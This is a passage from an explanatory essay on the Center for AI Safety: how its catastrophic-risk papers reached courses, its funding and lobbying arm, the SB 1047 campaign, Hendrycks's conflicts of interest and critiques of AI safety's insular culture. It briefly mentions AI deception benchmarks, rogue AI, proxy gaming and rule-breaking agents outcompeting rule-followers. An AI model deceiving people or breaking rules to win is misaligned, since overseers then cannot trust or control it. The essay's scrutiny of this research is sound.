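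Another student program set aside even less time. The plan for its first meeting, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, allotted 30 minutes to Nick Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will" and five minutes to the overview's chapter on the AI race, the latter only if the group got that far. One of the guest facilitators, Andy Zou, has written papers with Hendrycks, so the group had some connection to people close to CAIS.

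Both programs resemble the courses of BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, and the second is loosely based on one of them. BlueDot's podcast of course readings has an episode called *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, but its text is CAIS's web summary, which Holz and Evans also assigned. A separate BlueDot course text reprints a long passage on biological weapons from the paper. When a reading list includes the overview, students may be assigned the paper, an extract or the web summary, which takes a few minutes to read. Many more students have probably encountered the four categories than have read the paper.

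Arkose, which tries to interest machine-learning researchers in AI safety, recommends the overview paper itself. Its list, *AI Safety Papers*, places the paper second in an opening group of four, alongside more technical surveys. An advisory panel of experts helped Arkose choose the papers, so the listing is better evidence of standing among specialists than a student group's choice, but Arkose shares CAIS's aim of drawing researchers into the field.

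### CAIS's own course and textbook

CAIS had tried to get into university teaching before it published either paper. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, it presented a course by Hendrycks with lectures, readings and assignments, so that a university could teach it unchanged. According to the announcement, most existing material assumed readers unusually open to the idea of existential risk. CAIS thought it should drop that assumption if it wanted to reach more machine-learning researchers. The course applied the strategy of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" to teaching.

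The textbook and its online course, which CAIS launched in 2024, were for a different audience. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes the course as nine weeks of small discussion groups followed by a four-week personal project, free and open to people without technical training. The textbook's website lists projects from the spring 2025 group, including a method for judging how far to trust AI benchmarks and an essay on simply not building AGI. Hendrycks has since produced a shorter, updated version of the course in three modules for Coursera.

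The overview became the book's first chapter and partly shaped the structure of the whole book. CAIS says each of the four categories loosely corresponds to a later chapter.

| Category in the overview | Later chapter | What the chapter covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Governance | Rules for companies and countries; how widely to share access to advanced AI |
| AI race | Collective Action Problems | Game theory, bargaining and evolutionary pressure |
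| Organizational risks | Safety Engineering | Safety culture; managing unlikely but very damaging failures |
| Rogue AIs | Single-Agent Safety | Opaque systems, proxy gaming and attacks that fool a model |

The chapter on collective action partly provides what Cowen had asked for. Game theory can show how rivals who each act sensibly may all end up worse off, so the claim about racing no longer has to depend on stories and historical comparisons. But this result holds only for certain payoffs, and somebody would still have to show that AI companies face them. The pauses of 2026 suggest that the disadvantages of caution are sometimes small enough for a company to accept.

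In June 2025, Smith, a program manager at CAIS, wrote about Hendrycks's textbook to a mailing list of researchers interested in AI and collective decisions. In the message, *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, Smith (2025) reported that CAIS had taught more than 500 students with the book through its virtual course, and offered lecture slides to other teachers. Those students came to CAIS, so the number measures its outreach rather than adoption by universities. The only reply came from the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who recommended a free book of his own and did not comment on Hendrycks's.

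At least one outside course, Towards AGI's *Alignment and Safety*, lists the textbook, along with Hendrycks's earlier course and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". It lists neither of the 2023 papers.

### Workshops

Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have a main program and a set of workshops. The conferences reject most submissions to the main program after peer review, and universities give the accepted papers a lot of weight when hiring. A workshop is usually a one-day meeting on a single topic. Its organizers choose their own reviewers, accept a larger share of submissions and welcome unfinished work and opinion pieces. Most workshop papers don't count as formal publications, so authors can submit the same work to a conference later.

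Neither CAIS paper seems to have been on the program of a workshop at any of the three conferences. CAIS had the connections to arrange it, since Hendrycks helped organize a workshop on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS in 2022. An opinionated survey like the overview would also have suited a workshop better than the main program. Alignment researchers also hold their own meetings, and Arkose's list links to recordings from one in New Orleans in December 2023, the same month NeurIPS met there.

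As with the conferences, the authors may never have submitted either paper to a workshop. A workshop slot would have added little prestige, but it would have let machine-learning researchers question Hendrycks about the argument in person and in front of colleagues, as they could with MACHIAVELLI at ICML in the summer of 2023.

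## The Center for AI Safety as research group and advocacy group

Some machine-learning researchers may have judged the two papers by what they knew of CAIS. It does research and field-building, and has a separate lobbying arm that co-sponsored a California AI safety bill in 2024. An academic could reasonably ask whether an organization with these commitments would notice, or admit, if its warnings were mistaken.

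### A charity and its lobbying arm

The Center for AI Safety (2025) describes itself as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the usual form for a charity under US tax law. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it may do only a limited amount of lobbying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, formed in 2023, is a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare", organization. It can lobby for its cause without such a limit, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

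Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that it was created because policymakers had been asking for help and it could do more direct policy work than a charity can. The quotation comes from Pirate Wires, an online publication that criticized the California bill.

The fund's 2024 tax filing, reproduced by the data site Siviq, shows that it took in $3.58 million that year, about five times the $718,870 that Cause IQ lists for 2023. It spent $2.39 million, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists and $476,914 on lawyers. It had four employees and a board with two voting members, only one of them independent. Hendrycks was its president, an unpaid role that took about five hours a week. According to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, CAIS itself took in $10.2 million in 2024, nearly three times as much as its lobbying arm.

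The division between the two organizations keeps tax-deductible gifts from paying for unlimited lobbying. It does little to keep the research independent of the politics, because Hendrycks leads both.

### Who pays for the work

The largest known funder of CAIS was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It recommended a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*). Two more grants followed in early 2023. One, of $1,433,000, paid for the philosophy fellowship, a workshop and prizes at NeurIPS (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023)). The other was for $4,025,729 (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*).

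Open Philanthropy's last grant to CAIS, of $1,866,559, came four months after the overview. *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes it as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, and gives no reason for the exit. CAIS's main backer had therefore decided to end its support before the California campaign began, although its money could still have been covering some of CAIS's expenses during the campaign.

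CAIS also received money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. FTX's new managers asked a court to make CAIS hand over information about the payments. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reported that, according to their filing, CAIS had refused to account for the money voluntarily. This is FTX's account, but the alleged refusal is awkward for an organization that wants AI companies to be more open.

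| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $12.5 million in four grants | November 2022 to October 2023 |
| FTX | CAIS | At least $6.5 million | May to September 2022 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | CAIS | $2.5 million | 2023 and 2024 |
| Georgetown University | CAIS | $360,869, as part of a larger research grant | 2024 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | CAIS | $333,333 | 2024 |
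| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Action Fund | $772,000 recommended | 2025 |
| Jaan Tallinn | CAIS | $289,000 recommended, after an advance of $433,911 | 2025 |

The figures for the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Georgetown and OpenAI come from Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a list compiled from tax filings. The list is incomplete, and some entries do not show the original donor. The community foundation, for example, mostly passes on money for people who hold accounts with it. The Action Fund legally omits its donors' names from its public filing, so outsiders cannot tell who paid for most of its work in 2024.

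The grant from OpenAI's nonprofit came in the same year that OpenAI opposed the California bill, which CAIS supported, so accepting a company's money doesn't always mean agreeing with it. The grant was only about 3% of CAIS's revenue.

Tallinn's grants show how closely people in this field are connected. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators in three groups advised Tallinn on what to fund. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who measured how rarely AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other, were two of the three members of the group concerned with fairness. That group recommended nothing for either CAIS or the Action Fund, and Tallinn made the grants on the advice of the other two groups.

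### The California bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to undergo outside audits and adopt specific safeguards, including the ability to shut a model down. It would also have forbidden them to release models that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill had a good deal in common with the overview, which had recommended safety regulation, legal liability for developers and proof of low risk before open release. The similarity doesn't show that the paper inspired the bill. Wiener reportedly got the idea at gatherings in San Francisco where researchers, founders and activists discussed AI.

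The Action Fund was one of the bill's three co-sponsors, outside groups that help develop a bill and campaign for it. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organization, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted the state to provide computing power for academics. This account comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten, which relied partly on anonymous supporters of the bill. Its author, Scott Alexander, was not a neutral observer, since he also advised on Tallinn's grants in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

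The bill passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the State Senate by 29 to 9. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk and his company xAI supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

Machine-learning academics were divided over the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose work on image recognition helped start the current era of AI, opposed it. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, names Li among those who feared that the bill would stifle innovation. Li also had a financial interest. An article quoted on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she had founded an AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill, and that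 her published criticism didn't mention this.

The arguments over the bill were about its effects on developers and open-source software. A researcher could think the bill badly drafted and still accept everything in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, so opposition to it is poor evidence of how researchers received the papers.

SB 1047 gave practical importance to the dispute over what counts as AI safety. Victor Zhenyi Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) compares the bill with a 2022 White House document that treated discrimination as a safety problem. The bill was mainly concerned with mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could meet one document's standard for safety and fail the other's. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had worried that politicians would hear mostly from researchers who study catastrophes, and a state legislature came close to writing those researchers'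 definition of safety into law.

CAIS has not always been open about its part in SB 1047. In September 2025, its *AI Safety Newsletter #63* covered SB 53, a weaker successor to that bill, and blamed SB 1047's veto on industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. The article didn't mention that CAIS's lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047. The lobbying arm's public tax filing discloses this, but few newsletter readers would have checked it.

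### The Gray Swan dispute

While he was promoting SB 1047, Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company he had co-founded. He testified for the bill before a committee of the California legislature on 2 July 2024, when Gray Swan was still operating out of public view. The company launched on 16 July, having already won a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government. Its first products were Shade and Cygnet.

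People on social media immediately suggested that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. He replied on 17 July that the bill's auditors would check whether a company had done what it promised, much as an accounting firm would, and would not judge the quality of its safety tests. He said Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits.

On 19 July, Pirate Wires (2024) published the full allegation that CAIS's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name" and that the bill would create a market Hendrycks could profit from. Pirate Wires argued that even an accounting firm would need test results to audit, and that a tool like Shade could supply them.

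Parts of the story were weak. Pirate Wires had to correct its description of how the bill would handle auditors, and later clarified the order in which Wiener had contacted CAIS and the Action Fund. Calvin had also said that the fund only gave technical advice and that Wiener's staff made the final decisions. But the main argument was reasonable, because a law that makes companies follow safety plans will probably increase demand for safety testing, whoever does the audits.

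On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company also said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. Goldman confirmed the main steps in *Fortune* that November, including Hendrycks's post saying he would divest. Both sides therefore agree that he owned part of the company and gave it up within nine days of its launch.

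Accounts disagree about what Hendrycks's decision to give up his stake in the company shows about him. Astral Codex Ten values the stake at around $20 million and treats the decision as proof that he can't be bought. That figure is uncertain because the company is young and private and the blog is sympathetic. If it is even roughly right, greed is a poor explanation for his campaigning. But giving up the stake also shows how much he wanted the bill to pass, and a researcher who cares that much about a conclusion may find it hard to judge the evidence for it fairly. He had also testified for the bill before the public knew about the company, which divesting could not change.

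### Advising xAI and Scale AI

Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of the companies competing to build advanced AI, since Musk founded it in 2023. Shortly before, CAIS's newsletter had warned that a new company of Musk's would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks wrote to a senior employee to ask how xAI would approach safety, and that conversation led to the advisory role. He told *Time* that he still agreed with the warning, but that he expected xAI to become a leading company and would rather be advising it on safety.

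Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year and no shares for his position at xAI. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, for $12 a year and no shares, according to Goldman. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography from April 2025, still listed the xAI position.

These payments are too small to influence anyone. The influence and access that come with the roles are worth more, and the companies benefit from being able to name a well-known safety researcher as an adviser. The xAI role is also hard to reconcile with the overview, which argues that the good intentions of people inside AI companies can't withstand competition. Either one part-time adviser is unlikely to make much difference, or the overview is too pessimistic about people inside such companies.

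In the same profile, *Time* reported that Hendrycks gave an 80% chance of a catastrophe that kills all or most of humanity if there is an international arms race in AI. This estimate is narrower than the one Cowen had attributed to him five months earlier, which was for doom in general. The profile doesn't include his reasoning for the number.

### Research and campaigning in one organization

CAIS produces evidence that AI is dangerous, supports many of the researchers who might check that evidence, and campaigns for laws based on it. This arrangement could distort what researchers in the field believe, even if nobody involved is greedy or dishonest.

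In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 expect an AI catastrophe and 800 don't. Each would normally publish one paper a year on the subject. If grants and free computing power allow the worried researchers to publish three each, they will write 600 of the year's 1,400 papers, or 43%. Someone who judged the field by those papers would think the share of worried researchers was more than twice what it is, even though every author wrote what they believed. A lobbyist who then told legislators that the research was increasingly alarming would be telling the truth but misleading them about how many researchers are worried.

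CAIS is involved at each of these stages through the risk papers, its support for other researchers and its lobbying arm. Its staff also earn their living by studying AI risk. CAIS paid its executive director $321,000 in 2024, according to Lucido, a much larger financial interest than $13 a year from two companies.

A researcher who depends on CAIS's computers may also hesitate to criticize its papers. Such caution would be invisible, because outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher withheld a critique or saw no need for one. That makes the lack of detailed replies from machine-learning academics a little harder to interpret, though most of them have no connection to CAIS and could have criticized it without losing anything.

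CAIS's defenders can point out that Hendrycks's roles and many of the grants are on the public record, and that conference reviewers have accepted much of the technical work, including the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. Hendrycks also co-edited a special issue that included a long attack on the natural-selection paper, which an organization trying to silence criticism would have avoided. If he believes that AI could kill most of humanity, it would be strange for him to publish the argument and then do nothing. Researchers in other fields also act on their findings. The American Cancer Society funds cancer research and has a separate lobbying arm that campaigns for tobacco restrictions, and climate scientists regularly call for lower emissions.

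The comparison with public health is the best part of this defense, but the two cases differ in their evidence. By the time health charities were campaigning against smoking, several independent teams had found the link with lung cancer in different groups of people. A legislator who distrusted a charity could rely on those findings instead. No similar body of independent results supports the larger claims in the CAIS papers. CAIS's peer-reviewed technical work doesn't fill this gap, because even an excellent benchmark for deception in text-based games doesn't show that competition will lead to human extinction. The campaign depends more on the kind of argument made in the two papers, which were never peer reviewed.

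The defense based on disclosure is weaker. The public can learn about Hendrycks's positions, but the donors behind most of the Action Fund's 2024 income remain unknown, and Gray Swan became publicly known only after his testimony.

Advocacy by itself is no reason to reject the papers. The quality of their arguments doesn't depend on who wrote them, and Cowen, Boudry and Friederich all assessed the arguments without discussing who funded the papers. An author's interests matter more when readers have to take something on trust, such as the choice of examples or a probability of 80% given without a calculation.

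### The culture of AI safety research

The most detailed academic study of these concerns, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (*First Monday*, 2024), covers AI safety as a whole. It examines online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their account, the community's activities reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and spend evenings reading safety papers that other members had posted. Members take the community's ideas with them into companies, universities and policy organizations.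 They also describe how money from FTX's charitable fund helped the community grow in 2022.

CAIS fits this description well, but much of it would fit any young field. Machine learning has its own prizes, career paths and shared assumptions, and far more corporate money. In an introduction to the same issue of *First Monday*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer-science publications (reported in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If so, a machine-learning academic who dismisses CAIS is not necessarily a more neutral judge than one who works with it. Ahmed and colleagues explain how belief in AI catastrophe spreads, but a close community can still be right, so their account doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

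*Whose Safety?* (2026) calls the AI safety community insular and says it developed mainly outside universities, with overlapping funders. It builds on work by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace the movement's ideas to eugenics. An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is correct, and the CAIS papers' arguments about arms races and accidents don't rely on eugenics. The paper makes a better point about accountability when it says that AI companies wrote their safety frameworks internally, without democratic debate, even though the frameworks reflect one community's idea of which harms matter most.

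Some machine-learning academics share the concern about insularity. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the academics' suspicion to what one feels toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The article warns that a small group of funders, researchers and friends can mistake agreement among themselves for truth. It is one of the better critiques of the movement, and it discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is part of that movement.

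Krueger and Saphra were talking about the field, and neither mentions CAIS or its two papers in the article. Krueger endorsed Hendrycks's textbook, so he is hardly an opponent. Hendrycks is the only person from CAIS in the article, and he appears as a critic. He calls the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, "misguided", and attributes it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He evidently agrees that funders can steer safety research in the wrong direction, which is very close to the worry about CAIS.

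### A proposed code for safety research

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University took up the criticism by Ahmed and colleagues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arguing that ordinary machine-learning standards don't suit safety work. A system that gives correct answers 99.9% of the time would be a success in most of the field, but a safety researcher has to worry about the remaining 0.1%. Navaie proposed a code of eight principles, including independent verification and an explicit account of uncertainty. Journals, funders and laboratories would score research against them on a three-level scale. A separate scale sets out how much researchers should disclose when full openness would be dangerous or reveal trade secrets.

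Navaie tested the need for such rules on ten alignment papers, with these results:

- Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some substance.
- Four reported worst-case results or results under attack.
- One met the standard for openness.
- None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result.

Navaie treats the last result as the most important. The sample was only ten papers, so the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The test is also unfair to new work, because a paper usually can't cite replications that others do only after reading it. Navaie didn't compare these papers with ordinary machine-learning papers, so the results don't show that alignment research is worse. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

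Navaie also had eight alignment papers scored against the full code. Agreement between the scores was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. People can evidently apply the rules fairly consistently, but this doesn't show that following them makes research more reliable.

Navaie is mostly concerned with claims that a system is safe, and wants researchers to treat every such claim as false until it has survived severe tests. The CAIS papers warn of danger instead, and a rule that demanded proof only of safety would leave such warnings largely unchecked. LeCun and the other skeptics would have good reason to object. But independent verification could apply to warnings too. Researchers with no money or computing power from CAIS could test whether agents that break rules outcompete agents that follow them, and Hendrycks and his critics could agree on the test conditions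 in advance.
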